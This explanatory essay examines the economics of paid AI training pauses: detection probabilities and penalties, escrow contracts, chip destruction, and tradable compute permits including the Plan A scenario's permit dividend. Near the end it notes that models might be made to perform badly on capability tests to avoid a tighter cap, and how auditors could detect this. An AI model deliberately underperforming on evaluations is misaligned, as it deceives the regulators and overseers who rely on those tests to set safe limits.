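Inspections deter cheating only if a developer loses enough when they succeed. Suppose that secret training is worth *G* to a developer, that the funder would detect it with probability *p*, and that a developer caught cheating loses *F*, including its deposit and any payments it forfeits. If it keeps the benefit of the training even when caught, cheating does not pay as long as

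*F* > *G* ÷ *p*

If the funder can make the developer delete the model, cheating only pays when nobody notices, and a smaller penalty is enough:

*F* > *G* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

The table shows the result when secret training is worth $10 billion.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the developer keeps the gain ($ billion) | Penalty needed if it loses the gain ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 1 |
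| 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 25% | 40 | 30 |
| 10% | 100 | 90 |

A right to have the model deleted helps most when detection is likely. At a 10 percent chance of detection it does little, and few developers could or would put up $90 billion, so no realistic penalty can make up for inspections that almost never find violations.

Several weak detection methods can be fairly strong in combination. If accounts, satellites and whistleblowers each independently had a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret run, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 66 percent. The penalty needed when the developer keeps the gain would then fall from $33 billion to $15 billion. In practice the methods are not fully independent, because a project that is careful about secrecy will be harder to find with any of them.

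Better detection also saves the funder money, because it allows a smaller deposit, and the seller will add the cost of the deposit to its price. If a developer could earn 8 percent a year on its money, leaving $40 billion in a deposit for six months costs it $1.6 billion. Doubling the chance of detection from 25 to 50 percent halves the deposit and saves $800 million. By comparison, the Trump administration requested $450 million in fiscal year 2027 for the whole of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls. A funder could therefore spend heavily on inspectors and still pay less in total.

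A large penalty also deters honest developers from signing. If there is a 1 percent chance that inspectors will wrongly accuse an honest company, a $40 billion penalty costs it $400 million on average, and it will want to be paid that much more to sign. An anomaly in the power readings should therefore trigger an inspection, and only an independent panel should be able to take the deposit.

### Writing the contract

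If the funder pays at the end of each month, the developer risks the funder running out of money or changing its mind, which is a real danger if a legislature must approve the budget every year. An independent bank could hold the full amount from the start and release it month by month. For a deal with a Chinese developer, both sides would probably want a bank in a third country.

American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract clause that is meant to punish one party instead of compensating the other. A funder should therefore rely as much as it can on money it has not yet paid. If the total payment is $15 billion, the funder could hold all of it back until the end as a bonus for completing the pause. If secret training were worth $10 billion to the developer, this would deter cheating as long as the chance of detection was above two-thirds. If detection were less likely than that,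 the funder would need a deposit from the developer or a law that set fines.

Evidence of a violation may also appear after the pause ends. A former employee may talk, or the developer may release a new model sooner than seems possible. The contract could include a clawback, which makes the developer return payments if investigators later find a violation. But it is hard to recover money already spent on chips. It would be safer to hold back part of the payment until auditors have examined the next model's training records and confirmed that the work began after the pause.

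None of this would deter a developer that trains in secret on its government's orders, because the government could reimburse it for the lost deposit. The other side's best response would be to end its own pause. That threat is credible only if its developers can restart quickly, which also makes it easier for them to cheat.

### A pause, a delay and a pile of scrap

A paused developer can resume training as soon as the contract ends or it decides to break the contract. By contrast, diluted uranium cannot be used in nuclear weapons, according to *Highly Enriched Uranium Disposition* by the NNSA, the American agency that monitored the Russian programme. Russia would have had to enrich the uranium again, so the monitors could leave between visits without worrying that earlier dilution had been reversed.

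Destroyed chips are the nearest equivalent. Their owner would have to buy new ones, which takes time and money, but destruction also requires the limits on replacement described earlier. For a short pause, destroying chips costs more than renting them to sit idle. At 2025 prices, 16 H100s for $500,000 is about $31,000 each, while six months' rent at $1.60 an hour is about $7,000 per chip. If the funder had to pay full rent for idle chips, buying and destroying them would become cheaper after a little over two years. If the developer can earn money from customers during the pause, it will accept less than full rent, so the break-even comes later.

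A notice period would slow a return to training without destroying anything. The MIRI draft treaty requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and, during that year, to hand over its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues admit that such rules are hard to enforce. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

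Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but left them out of the draft. Plan A includes a milder version that would let either government halt the chips' work at any time. The necessary security may not be ready soon, and Plan A would use cruder switches until it is. A government would have to be very confident in the technology before it gave a rival the power to shut down chips that its own hospitals and banks were using.

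Removing the fast connections between chips may be a workable compromise for a contract with a company. The chips could still serve many customers over slower links, and an inspector could keep the removed equipment in a locked store. Reinstalling it across a large data centre would probably take weeks and be hard to hide from anyone in the building. The developer would charge more for this than for a simple promise to stop, since some customers would get slower service and it would lose weeks to reinstallation at the end of the pause.

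## Tradable compute permits, where developers pay

A government could also cap total training compute and charge developers for permits to train, instead of paying them to stop. It would issue permits that add up to the cap, forbid training without enough of them, and let developers trade them. Economists call this cap-and-trade, and the European Union has used it for carbon dioxide since 2005.

Permits require the same inspectors as a paid pause. They also require a law, so a private donor could not set up the scheme alone. But the government does not have to worry about holdouts, because a developer that refuses to buy permits has to stop training. The cap also applies to every developer in the country, so none falls behind a domestic rival by being the only one to cut back.

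In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes permits for training runs above a compute threshold. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, and safer developers would need fewer permits for the same run. A run of 20 units would need 16 permits with a multiplier of 0.8 and 30 with a multiplier of 1.5.

With a multiplier, the number of permits no longer fixes the amount of training. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, 60 permits would allow 75 units of training. The evaluators would also be under great pressure, because their verdicts could be worth billions of dollars. The AI Futures Project expects the same problem with one of its ideas for American companies, a legal limit on the existential risk each may create, such as 1 percent a month. The project would average the estimates of several outside assessors,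 giving each assessor the same weight for every company.

Christoph himself warns that developers might split a large run into pieces below the threshold, and that regulators might issue too many permits. The EU did this at first with its emissions permits, and their price crashed until regulators tightened the cap. He reports that emissions covered by the EU's permits have since fallen by about 47 percent, though subsidies for renewable power also contributed.

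### Three ways to reach the same cap

Suppose two developers have enough chips for 100 units of training, 60 at A and 40 at B, and the government wants no more than 60 units in total. Each developer would give up its least valuable training first. The first unit costs it $20 million to give up, the second $40 million, and so on up to $400 million for the twentieth. (The figures are invented.)

The cheapest way to reach the cap is for each developer to give up 20 units, which costs each about $4 billion. A price of $400 million per unit achieves this in three ways.

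In an auction of 60 permits, A buys 40 for $16 billion and B buys 20 for $8 billion. If the government instead gives each developer 30 free permits, A buys 10 from B for $4 billion. In a buy-back, the government pays each developer $400 million for each unit the developer gives up, or $8 billion in total. The table includes the $4 billion that each developer loses by training less.

| | Auctioned permits | Free permits | Buy-back |
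|---|---|---|---|
| Units A trains on | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Units B trains on | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A's gain or loss ($ billion) | −20 | −8 | +4 |
| B's gain or loss ($ billion) | −12 | 0 | +4 |
| Government's gain or loss ($ billion) | +24 | 0 | −16 |

The gains and losses add up to −$8 billion in every column, because the cut costs the same whoever pays for it. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain freely and at no cost, a resource ends up in the same use whoever owns the right to it at the start, but the initial owner ends up richer. Developers own the right to train in a buy-back, so the public has to buy it from them, whereas in an auction the public owns the right and sells it to developers.

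### Where the three designs differ

If permits are auctioned, a new third developer with 10 units has to buy them in the auction or from the others, so the price rises and total training stays at 60. Under a buy-back, the government has to pay the newcomer as well or accept more training. Free permits based on past training are a gift to established developers, and a newcomer has to buy from them.

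The government's budget also matters, because taxes discourage some useful work and investment. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents, raising $16 billion for the buy-back adds $4.8 billion to its cost. Using the $24 billion from the auction to cut other taxes saves $7.2 billion. The resulting $12 billion difference between the two policies is larger than the cost of the training cut itself.

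Developers' budgets also limit what they can pay for permits. B may have training plans worth $12 billion but be unable to raise $8 billion for permits before it has a model to sell. Permits would then go to the developer with the most cash, even if another could make better use of them. The government could reduce this problem by letting developers pay in instalments.

With only two developers, neither the buy-back nor the permit market would be very competitive. In the buy-back, each developer could hold out for more than $400 million per unit. In the permit market, a developer that owns most of the permits could refuse to sell to its rival. Coase's result assumes that the two sides reach every bargain that would benefit both, which is least likely when one gains from the other's failure.

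The government may also misjudge what training is worth. Suppose giving up any unit costs developers $200 million more than the government expected. If it has fixed the price at $400 million, each developer gives up only 10 units, and 80 units of training go ahead instead of 60. Training stays within the cap if the government has instead fixed the quantity at 60, but the price rises to $600 million.

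Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 how to choose between fixing a price and fixing a quantity. Let *c* be how much more each additional unit costs to give up than the one before, and let *b* be how much less safety it adds. If the cost per unit differs from the forecast by a typical amount σ, fixing the price is better on average by

σ² × (*c* − *b*) ÷ (2*c*²)

This assumes that *b* and *c* are constant and that surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about safety. In the example, σ is $200 million, and *c* is $10 million with two developers sharing the cut. If every unit of training is equally dangerous, *b* is zero and fixing the price is better by $2 billion. If the danger is concentrated in the last few units, *b* might be $30 million, which makes the cap better by $4 billion. A government that fears crossing a dangerous threshold should therefore prefer a cap, even if it does not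 know where the threshold is.

Weitzman's choice between fixing a price and fixing a quantity is separate from who pays. A reverse auction with a target of 40 units fixes the quantity, so the bill would rise from $16 billion to $24 billion if costs were higher than expected. A standing offer of $400 million per unit fixes the price. Some carbon markets combine the two by selling extra permits once the price reaches a ceiling. A ceiling on the price of compute permits would allow more training when developers valued it most, which might also be when it was most dangerous.

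### Plan A's permits and dividend

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, contains the most ambitious permit proposal. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and to delay its creation until 2040. Their deal, Plan A, includes caps on the production of robots and computing hardware. Governments auction permits to build them and distribute the revenue to their citizens as a dividend. Permit holders may trade the permits freely.

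Robots could quickly build new chip factories if the deal broke down, so companies may use them in industry only inside special economic zones. Inspectors monitor these zones much as they monitor data centres.

According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong commentary on the scenario, the caps let production grow fourfold each year. In 2032 the American caps are 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. The compute cap is 250 times the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, so these permits would slow growth but not reduce compute below today's level. Rodriguez and Cox, in notes to a podcast about the plan, describe a tighter limit of one doubling a year. Over five years, production could grow 32-fold under that limit, compared with about 1,000-fold if it quadrupled each year.

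In the scenario, a permit for one robot costs about $200,000, and the dividend in 2032 is $45,000 a person. These figures are roughly consistent, since selling 80 million robot permits would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of 340 million Americans. But if 20 million of those robots already existed, selling the other 60 million permits would raise only $35,000 a person, and compute permits would have to provide the rest of the dividend.

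The sums depend on very fast growth. American output grows by more than 80 percent a year in the scenario, while the forecast in the LessWrong commentary is 30 to 60 percent. In *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast with two of the scenario's authors, the dividend reaches $1 million a year and then $10 million by 2040. If growth is much slower, companies will pay far less for permits, and the dividend will shrink.

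Even a much smaller dividend would give voters a reason to support the deal. According to the commentary, the payments make Plan A politically safer than a nearly complete pause, which would slow the economy more. A buy-back would instead give public money to developers.

The commentary discusses an objection from Tom Davidson, who worries about letting so much compute accumulate. If the deal collapsed, developers could use those chips to race much faster than if there had been no deal. The commentary argues that the danger depends more on how well researchers understand AI alignment by then than on how fast developers race. Both could be right, but a government that doubts the deal will last should prefer a lower cap.

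### A tax on capital by another name

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a survey published in September, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) interpret Plan A's permits as a tax on capital combined with a basic income. Suppose a chip will earn $40,000 over its life. A 50 percent tax on those earnings would take $20,000, the same as a $20,000 permit. In both cases, the government can divide the money equally among citizens.

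Developers pay for a permit before the chip earns anything. If the chip then earns only half as much as expected, the tax bill falls to $10,000, but the permit buyer has already paid $20,000. Growiec and colleagues see an advantage in collecting the money before anyone builds the hardware, because the owner then has fewer chances to hide income or move it abroad.

Their survey also explains why the scheme charges for hardware. They expect that once AI can do all essential work, software will be abundant and the machines that run it will be scarce, so nearly all income will go to the owners of those machines. A tax on the use of AI models would then raise little, whereas a tax on chips and robots would still work. If the government taxes capital at a rate τ and pays the money out equally, the variance of incomes, a measure of inequality, falls to

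(1 − τ)²

times its level without the tax. A 50 percent tax therefore cuts the variance to a quarter.

Under Plan A's permits, a small group would still own the machines. In their survey, Growiec and colleagues compare this with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the machines. Owners who only pay a tax or buy permits have a reason to lobby for smaller payments to the public. The survey covers inequality and assumes that people keep control of AI, so it doesn't address whether the caps would make loss of control less likely.

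### Permits for running models

A cap-and-trade proposal from January 2026 would limit the electricity that companies use to run AI models for customers, but would not limit training. It aims to lower emissions and create more opportunities for small companies and academics. Its designers thought a cap on all AI computation would harm research.

Each company would receive free allowances equal to

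output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP the company uses, and the benchmark is a standard amount of power per FLOP. The regulator could raise the assistance factor above one to reward clean energy or lower it to punish violations. A company that needs less power per FLOP than the benchmark has allowances left over to sell. At a factor of one, a company given allowances for an output of 100 units could run 125 if it needed 20 percent less power per unit than the benchmark, but only 80 if it needed 25 percent more.

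The proposal includes a simple model of how much a company would compute. More computation *x* makes its AI better, but with diminishing returns, and each unit costs *a*. The company chooses *x* to maximise

−*x*^(−*k*) − *ax*

where *k* describes how quickly performance improves. Without allowances, the best choice is

*x* = (*k* ÷ *a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

With allowances that trade at a price *b*, each unit the company uses is one it can't sell, so the true cost of a unit rises from *a* to *a* + *b*:

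*x* = (*k* ÷ (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1))

If *k* is 1 and both *a* and *b* are 0.01, the company cuts its computation from 10 units to about 7.1. In the designers' simulations, companies reduced computation at every cost tested, whether the allowance price was fixed or rose with cost. The designers also find that a company can end up better off if its allowance is large enough. In this example, it gains if it receives more than about 8.3 units.

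However, the model takes the allowance price as given. If every company received 10 units and wanted to use 7.1, they would all try to sell and find no buyers. The price would fall to zero, and companies would no longer reduce their compute use. Some companies must be short of allowances for others to profit from selling them.

Two other features make the scheme unsuitable for limiting frontier risk. It gives more allowances to companies that compute more, and companies can run more computation on the same power as chips improve. It also exempts training, so a company short of allowances could move chips from serving customers to training. The scheme might therefore speed up the work that a paid pause would try to stop.

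The University of Maryland's all-pay auction, mentioned earlier, is designed to make models safer rather than to reduce computation. A developer's bid is what it spends on making its model comply. The regulator rejects models below a minimum standard and gives extra rewards to developers whose models do better than their peers'. The researchers report that the auction raised compliance by 20 percent and participation by 15 percent compared with a minimum standard alone. The rewards could complement a cap, but only if regulators can measure the kind of safety they care about.

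### Free permits and a later buy-back

A government can also combine the two approaches by issuing free permits and buying some back later. Suppose it gives A and B 30 free permits each, then decides that 60 units of training is too much and 40 would be safer. Each developer has to give up another 10 units, and giving up the last one costs it $600 million. At that price, the government pays $12 billion for 20 permits. The original cap had already removed 40 units without compensation. Otherwise, the government would have had to buy 60 units at the same price, for $36 billion.

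Australia has done this with river water. State governments in the Murray–Darling Basin, the country's main farming region, had given farmers rights to more water than the rivers could safely provide. The states capped withdrawals in the 1990s and let farmers trade their rights. From 2008 the national government bought rights from farmers willing to sell and left the water in the rivers.

Some farmers had never used their water rights, and trading gave them a reason to sell to someone who would. Buyers of compute permits could also put idle ones to use, so a government should cancel unused permits before trading begins. A water right was also only a share of the water available that season, so the amount a purchase returned to the rivers depended on rainfall. A compute permit for a number of chips would be similarly imprecise, since faster chips would allow more training. Permits that state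 a number of FLOP avoid this problem.

The water purchases were unpopular in towns that depended on irrigation. In 2015 parliament limited them to 1,500 billion litres, and in 2023 it removed the limit. Cuts in AI training would probably cause less local opposition, because the data centres could keep serving customers.

A government may not have to buy permits back. The 1990 American law that created tradable permits for sulphur dioxide stated that a permit was not property, so the government could reduce the number of permits without compensation. A compute law could do the same. The government could then still buy permits back to win developers' support, and developers would have less reason to hold out for a high price.

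Philanthropists could also buy permits and retire them unused. They would not need a baseline, because the cap already fixes the total. At $400 million a permit, retiring five would cost $2 billion and prevent five units of training. But if the government had issued more permits than developers wanted, the donor would be retiring permits that nobody would have used. The government could also cancel the effect by issuing five more.

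### When the leader collects the permits

Tradable permits can concentrate training in the leading company. In the example, A has 40 permits and B has 20. B would accept no less than $12 billion for all its permits, because its remaining training is worth that much to it. A could use them for extra training worth about $4 billion, so it would buy B out if removing its rival were worth more to A than the $8 billion difference. That difference is only about half a percent of Anthropic's value at the price of its November share offering.

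A would then train on 60 units, as many as it would have used without a cap. Total training would be 40 percent lower, but the largest possible run would be as big as before, as in the worked auction. This would strengthen the objection that limits on AI protect the leaders. Carbon markets don't have this problem, because it makes little difference to the climate which factory uses a permit.

A could also buy B's permits and leave them unused. Total training would fall further, which a government worried about safety might welcome, but B would still be unable to compete. The government could limit how many permits a developer may hold, counting those held by its subsidiaries and by any company that buys on its behalf. Letting permits expire would stop developers from hoarding them for later, but it wouldn't stop A from buying them to keep them from B.

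Expiry also keeps developers from saving permits for one enormous training run. Carbon markets often let companies save permits, which helps them cope with a bad year, but a developer that saved 40 compute permits a year for three years could use all 120 at once. A compute market should therefore let developers save few permits or none, and set a separate limit on the size of a single run.

### Who would want a higher cap?

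Developers that need more permits would lobby to raise the cap, while those with permits to sell would want to keep it low. The public might also want more training if it received the auction revenue. In the example, 60 permits raise $24 billion. Reducing the cap to 50 would increase revenue slightly, because the price would rise to $500 million per permit. Reducing it to 20 would cut revenue to $16 billion and everyone's dividend by a third. A government could avoid this by paying a fixed dividend from general taxes, although voters might then care less about the scheme.

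The LessWrong commentary predicts similar disputes over the robot caps in Plan A. It suggests that Democrats might demand low caps to protect jobs, while Republicans might demand high ones to increase wealth. It also says there is no obvious way to divide a cap between countries. China would object to equal limits per person if they reduced its lead in robots, and the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already had. The commentary therefore suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two.

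At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed earlier, a cap of 60 units would need to fall to about 21 after one year to hold capabilities steady. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring the capabilities of companies' models, including unreleased ones, and using the results to adjust its proposed compute shares. A regulator could adjust a permit cap the same way. Developers might make their models do badly on the tests to avoid a lower cap, though the group thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks.

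A published schedule of annual cuts to the cap would let developers plan ahead. They would also pay less for long-lived permits if they knew that each would cover less training every year. But the schedule could be far too generous if algorithms improved faster than expected, so the law should let the regulator lower the cap ahead of schedule without a new vote by the legislature.
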